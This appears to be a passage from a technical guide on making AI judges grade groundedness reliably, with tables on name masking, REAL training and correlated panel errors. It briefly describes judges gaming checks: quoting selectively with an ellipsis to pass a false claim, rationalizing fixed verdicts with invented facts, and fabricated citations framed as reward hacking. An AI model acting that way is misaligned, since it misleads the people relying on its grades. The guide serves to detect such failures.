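Ellipses also need a rule. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fabricated legal citations, lets an ellipsis stand for omitted text but fails the whole quotation if any visible part is missing from the court's opinion. That rule suits lawyers' quotations but is too loose for a judge that might quote selectively to pass a claim. If a document says "The tower is not open on Mondays", the judge could quote it as "The tower is ... open on Mondays" and still pass the check. A developer can prevent this by banning ellipses and letting the judge give several separate quotations.

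Some correct verdicts have no quotation to check. The claim "The leaflet doesn't explain the tower's name" is supported because the leaflet contains no such explanation, so the program should skip claims of this kind. The program also can't catch a judge that wrongly marks "opened in 1887" as unsupported, because that verdict comes without a quotation. Requiring quotations for "contradicted" verdicts helps a little, since a judge relying on background knowledge for the year 1889 would then have to quote that year from the leaflet.

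The largest gap is that a quotation can match the document without supporting the claim. For "named after Gustave Eiffel", a judge could quote the words "Eiffel Tower" from the leaflet. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a similar problem with academic references. Its automatic check agreed with human labels on only 46 percent of a sample, partly because it couldn't determine whether a real work supported the claim. A language model reviewed the references that the check had not confirmed, but the study accepted the confirmed ones without review, which proved unreliable. A matching quotation therefore also needs a check that it supports the claim.

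### A second judge that sees only the quotation

The further check can be a second judge that receives the claim and the quotation, but not the documents or the first judge's verdict or reasoning. It decides whether the quotation alone establishes the claim. When the quotation is only "Eiffel Tower", it is much easier to notice that the claim about Gustave Eiffel is unsupported than it would be in a long document.

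Jacovi and colleagues' second query worked in much the same way. It reduced false passes but increased false fails. Quotations often lose meaning outside their context, which may explain part of that increase. For example, "It has three visitor levels" doesn't identify the tower. A developer can send the second judge the preceding sentence and the heading along with the quotation. If the second judge rejects a quotation, the first judge can look for a better one before the claim fails.

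The second judge has background knowledge too, so it may accept "Eiffel Tower" as evidence for the origin of the name. It also isn't shown passages that contradict the quotation. If one page gives 1887 and another gives 1889, a quotation from the first page will look sufficient. The first judge should therefore also quote any evidence against the claim, and the second judge should be given the quotations for and against it.

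### Judges that defend a verdict they have already reached

A quotation is weaker evidence if the judge chose its verdict first and then looked for something to quote. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) studied this in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which can fill in the words of its answer in any order. The model judged whether real-world claims were true, using evidence supplied with each one. It settled on a verdict within the first few generation steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first.

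Devasier then forced the model to justify a wrong verdict. In 44 percent of cases, the justification contradicted the forced verdict. In 37 percent the model defended the verdict with faulty logic, in 13 percent it invented facts, and in 6 percent it failed in some other way. If the model had to quote its evidence, a string match could catch the invented facts but not the faulty logic. In one example of faulty logic, the evidence was that Jammu and Kashmir had never been on the UN Security Council's agenda, and the model concluded that it must have been removed from a list of disputes.

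These results come from one small model of an unusual kind. Most judges write from left to right, so putting the justification first can influence the verdict, but the order made little difference to the two ordinary models in the study. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.5 percent with the justification first and 69.7 percent with the verdict first, while Qwen3-8B scored 88.0 and 89.5 percent. Asking for the quotation before the verdict may therefore achieve little by itself.

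A stricter method has the judge first write notes with quotations, which it cannot change later, and then score from those notes alone. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each judge compared two summaries, one labelled as written by a language model and the other as written by an older system. In most tests, the same language model had written both.

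The judges first saw false labels and then the true ones. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed their choice in 76 to 85 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 22 percent for those using locked notes. Without labels, the judges with locked notes declared a tie in 82 to 94 percent of comparisons. Two people who checked 100 of the pairs called more than 90 of them ties, so most of those verdicts were probably reasonable. But a judge that always answered "tie" would never change its choice, so the low rate of changed choices doesn't show that the quotations determined the verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues also didn't test whether their method reduces reliance on background knowledge.

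*Cherry-pick Override*, which is closer to groundedness grading, gave newer judges 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly gave a one-sided verdict on 44 of them. In a separate query about whether the evidence conflicted, it identified evidence on both sides for 29 of those 44 and quoted a passage for each side. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same for 28 of its 45 one-sided verdicts. A judge can therefore give a one-sided verdict even when it is able to find the evidence for both sides.

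Having the judge list the evidence on each side before deciding, in a separate conversation, helped only partly. GPT-5.6 Terra gave one-sided verdicts on 18 percent of the conflicting claims, down from 29 percent, but it wrongly reported a conflict for 20 percent of claims with one-sided evidence, up from 9 percent. The open model gpt-oss-120b reduced its one-sided verdicts from 48 to 39 percent without a similar rise in false reports of conflict, and Mistral Small 4 didn't improve. The labels are uncertain. In a trial review of 20 claims, one person found a real conflict in three and another found one in two, and they agreed on none of them.

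### Replacing names with neutral labels

Changing the names in both the documents and the claim can be part of ordinary grading as well as a test for leakage. A program can replace each name with a label for its type. The claim about the name then becomes "Tower A is named after Person B", which the judge can't confirm from memory. The labels can also keep the judge from wrongly failing the claim "opened in 1887".

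The table shows how masking affected inference when memory favored the right answer and when it favored the wrong one. Scores run from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). The first three rows come from McKenna and colleagues and the last two from Liu and colleagues, who used newer models and gave them no worked examples.

| Model | Memory right, names | Memory right, labels | Memory wrong, names | Memory wrong, labels |
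|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 52.1 | 8.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 67.1 | 10.8 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 58.1 | 31.5 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.0 | 69.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.1 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 2.4 |

Masking narrowed the gap between the two conditions for every model. For GPT-3.5, it fell from 74.2 to 48.3 points. But a smaller gap doesn't always mean better performance. LLaMA-65B improved substantially where memory had led to errors, while the gap for the two newer models narrowed almost entirely because they did worse where memory had helped. On RTE-1, the dataset with more varied sentences, LLaMA-65B's gap instead grew from 24.7 to 28.8 points.

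Masking also removes information that the judge needs. When labels replaced the names, all three models in McKenna and colleagues' study accepted fewer valid conclusions and relied more on word frequency. The average difference between pairs that fit the frequency pattern and pairs that broke it rose from 10.1 to 16.1 points.

Liu and colleagues' own method swaps names to create premises that the model accepts as true. It raised Llama 3 70B's overall score from 36.7 to 50.9, and its score on cases where its errors came from relying on memory from 0.0 to 23.8. The method typically uses about ten alternatives for each premise, but the specific facts in a leaflet would rarely have that many true counterparts.

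With real documents, the accuracy of the grades depends heavily on the masking program. If it treats "the US" and "the United States" as different places, the judge will fail supported claims. It may also leave clues, since a judge could recognise Tower A from a description of a wrought-iron tower built for a world's fair in Paris. As a precaution, a developer can grade both the original and masked versions and have a person review claims that get different verdicts. Masking is easier in the second judge's input, which contains only a claim and a short quotation.

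### Asking about truth and support separately

A judge could answer two questions about each claim: "Is it true?" and "Do the documents support it?" Only the second answer would affect the grade. Asking the questions separately might make the judge less likely to let its belief about whether the claim is true affect its verdict on support.

No published study seems to have tested this idea. The separate query in *Cherry-pick Override* shows that a direct question can bring out information that a judge's verdict ignored, but that query concerned conflicting evidence, not background knowledge. Asking about truth could even increase leakage by prompting the judge to recall the real answer just before it grades, so it seems safer to ask the two questions in separate conversations.

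The judge's answers about truth would be useful even if the method didn't reduce leakage, because they identify the claims where those answers and the support verdicts should differ. These are the best claims for a person to check. To test whether the method reduces leakage, a developer could run the judge on the matched true and false claims from a leakage audit and compare the leakage rates with one question and with two.

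### Training a judge on missing evidence

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* describes REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), a training method that shows a model each claim twice. The model learns to give the correct verdict and cite the evidence when it has the full context, and to answer "not enough information" and cite nothing when the evidence has been deleted.

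Let *c* be the claim, *S* the sentences in the context, $E^*$ the sentences that settle the claim, and $l^*$ the correct verdict. Training adjusts the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(l^*, E^* \mid c, S) \; - \; \log P(\text{not enough information}, \varnothing \mid c, S \setminus E^*),$$

where $S \setminus E^*$ is the context without the evidence and $\varnothing$ means no citations. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the first term. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 when it has the evidence but abstains with probability only 0.1 when the evidence is gone. Using natural logarithms, the first term is 0.11 and the second is 2.30, so nearly all the pressure to change comes from the case that ordinary fine-tuning ignores.

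The deletions have to be thorough, because any leftover evidence would teach the model to reject supported claims. FEVER's evidence labels are incomplete, so Deng and colleagues had three other models look for more evidence and counted the sentences that most of them chose as evidence too.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER alone and tested it on four datasets. The table gives accuracy and immediate sensitivity (the share of accuracy lost after the first deletion, so higher is better).

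| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning: accuracy | Ordinary fine-tuning: sensitivity | REAL: accuracy | REAL: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.2% | 10.8% | 95.7% | 99.1% |
| SciFact | 90.0% | 9.8% | 89.4% | 92.2% |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.5% | 3.9% | 74.9% | 95.6% |
| Check-COVID | 87.9% | 9.2% | 88.9% | 92.6% |

On FEVER, the model with ordinary fine-tuning still gave the original verdict for about 86 percent of claims after the first deletion, compared with about 1 percent for REAL. Training on the deleted contexts accounts for nearly all of this difference. When Deng and colleagues left out those contexts but kept the additional evidence labels, sensitivity was again only 10.8 percent. REAL also raised the sensitivity of another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, from 60.0 to 99.0 percent on FEVER.

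However, the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning makes REAL look better than it should. Llama-3.1-8B had a sensitivity of 43.8 percent before any fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning made that much worse. This is probably because Deng and colleagues left out claims labelled "not enough information", so the ordinary training data never rewarded abstaining. The model may have learned not to abstain. A fairer comparison would add naturally unsupported claims to the ordinary training data.

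The test also repeats the training pattern, since both delete sentences from a document that originally settled the claim. REAL might partly have learned to recognise signs of deletion, such as gaps in the sentence numbering. The behaviour carries over to new subjects in the other three datasets, but those tests delete sentences too. The test sets included no claims that were unsupported without any deletion, such as a claim about Gustave Eiffel checked against a leaflet that never mentioned him.

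REAL's lower accuracy on Climate-FEVER suggests that it may abstain too often when the evidence consists of isolated sentences, as it does in that dataset. But every claim in the test had a definite verdict, which favoured the model that rarely abstained, so the 9.6-point difference may overstate the problem.

REAL addresses only one direction of leakage. It trains a model to reject "has three visitor levels" when the leaflet lacks that line, but not to reject the correct claim "opened in 1887" when the leaflet gives a different, wrong year. Most of its training documents are probably accurate, so the model usually gets the same reward whether it follows the document or its memory. To cover both directions, a developer could add documents with altered facts and train the model to follow the altered text.

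### Why a panel shares its members' mistakes

Background knowledge is a likely source of the mistakes that judges share. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so nearly all of them can state where the Eiffel Tower's name comes from. If they all pass that claim for this reason when the supplied documents don't support it, the unanimous vote makes the wrong verdict look more certain.

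*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this overlap on 1,000 items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of them, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of *k* judges is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

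A stricter voting rule can prevent errors only when the judges disagree. In *Cherry-pick Override*, a panel of three judges wrongly gave one-sided verdicts on 27 conflicting claims for which all three votes were available. The judges were unanimous on 14, and on the other 13 the majority outvoted a judge that had not taken a side. Reporting a conflict whenever any judge detected one lowered the error rate on conflicting claims from 18.7 to 10.0 percent, but accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78 to 67 percent.

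For groundedness, the equivalent rule is to pass a claim only if every judge passes it. If three judges each wrongly failed 10 percent of supported claims, and their errors were independent, this rule would fail 27 percent of supported claims. If the judges tended to make the same errors, that figure would be lower, but all three would also agree in passing more unsupported claims.

### Comparing the costs

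The measures differ in cost and in which of the judge's two typical mistakes they can correct.

| Measure | Extra cost | Wrongly passing "named after Gustave Eiffel" | Wrongly failing "opened in 1887" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation match | almost none | caught if the quotation is invented | caught only if the judge chose "contradicted" |
| Quotation-only judge | one short call per passed claim | caught unless it also relies on memory | missed |
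| Masked names | a masking program, and a second grading to compare versions | less likely | less likely |
| Separate truth question | one short call per claim | untested | untested |
| REAL | labelled evidence and a training run | less likely | not covered by the training |
| Panel of three | two more full gradings | caught if two judges fail the claim | caught if two judges pass the claim |

Long documents increase the differences in computation. Suppose an answer has 25 claims and the supplied context is 32,000 tokens long. If the quotation-only judge uses 200 tokens per claim, it reads at most 5,000 tokens. Two additional panel members each read the whole context, which adds at least 64,000 tokens. REAL adds no computation to each grading, but it requires a model whose weights the developer can train, which rules out many of the strongest judges.

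The quotation match costs little enough to run on every answer, and the quotation-only judge is worth adding where false passes do the most harm. For documents about famous people or places, where leakage is most likely, a masked second grading is probably a better use of money than a panel, because masking keeps some of the knowledge that panel members share from affecting the grade.
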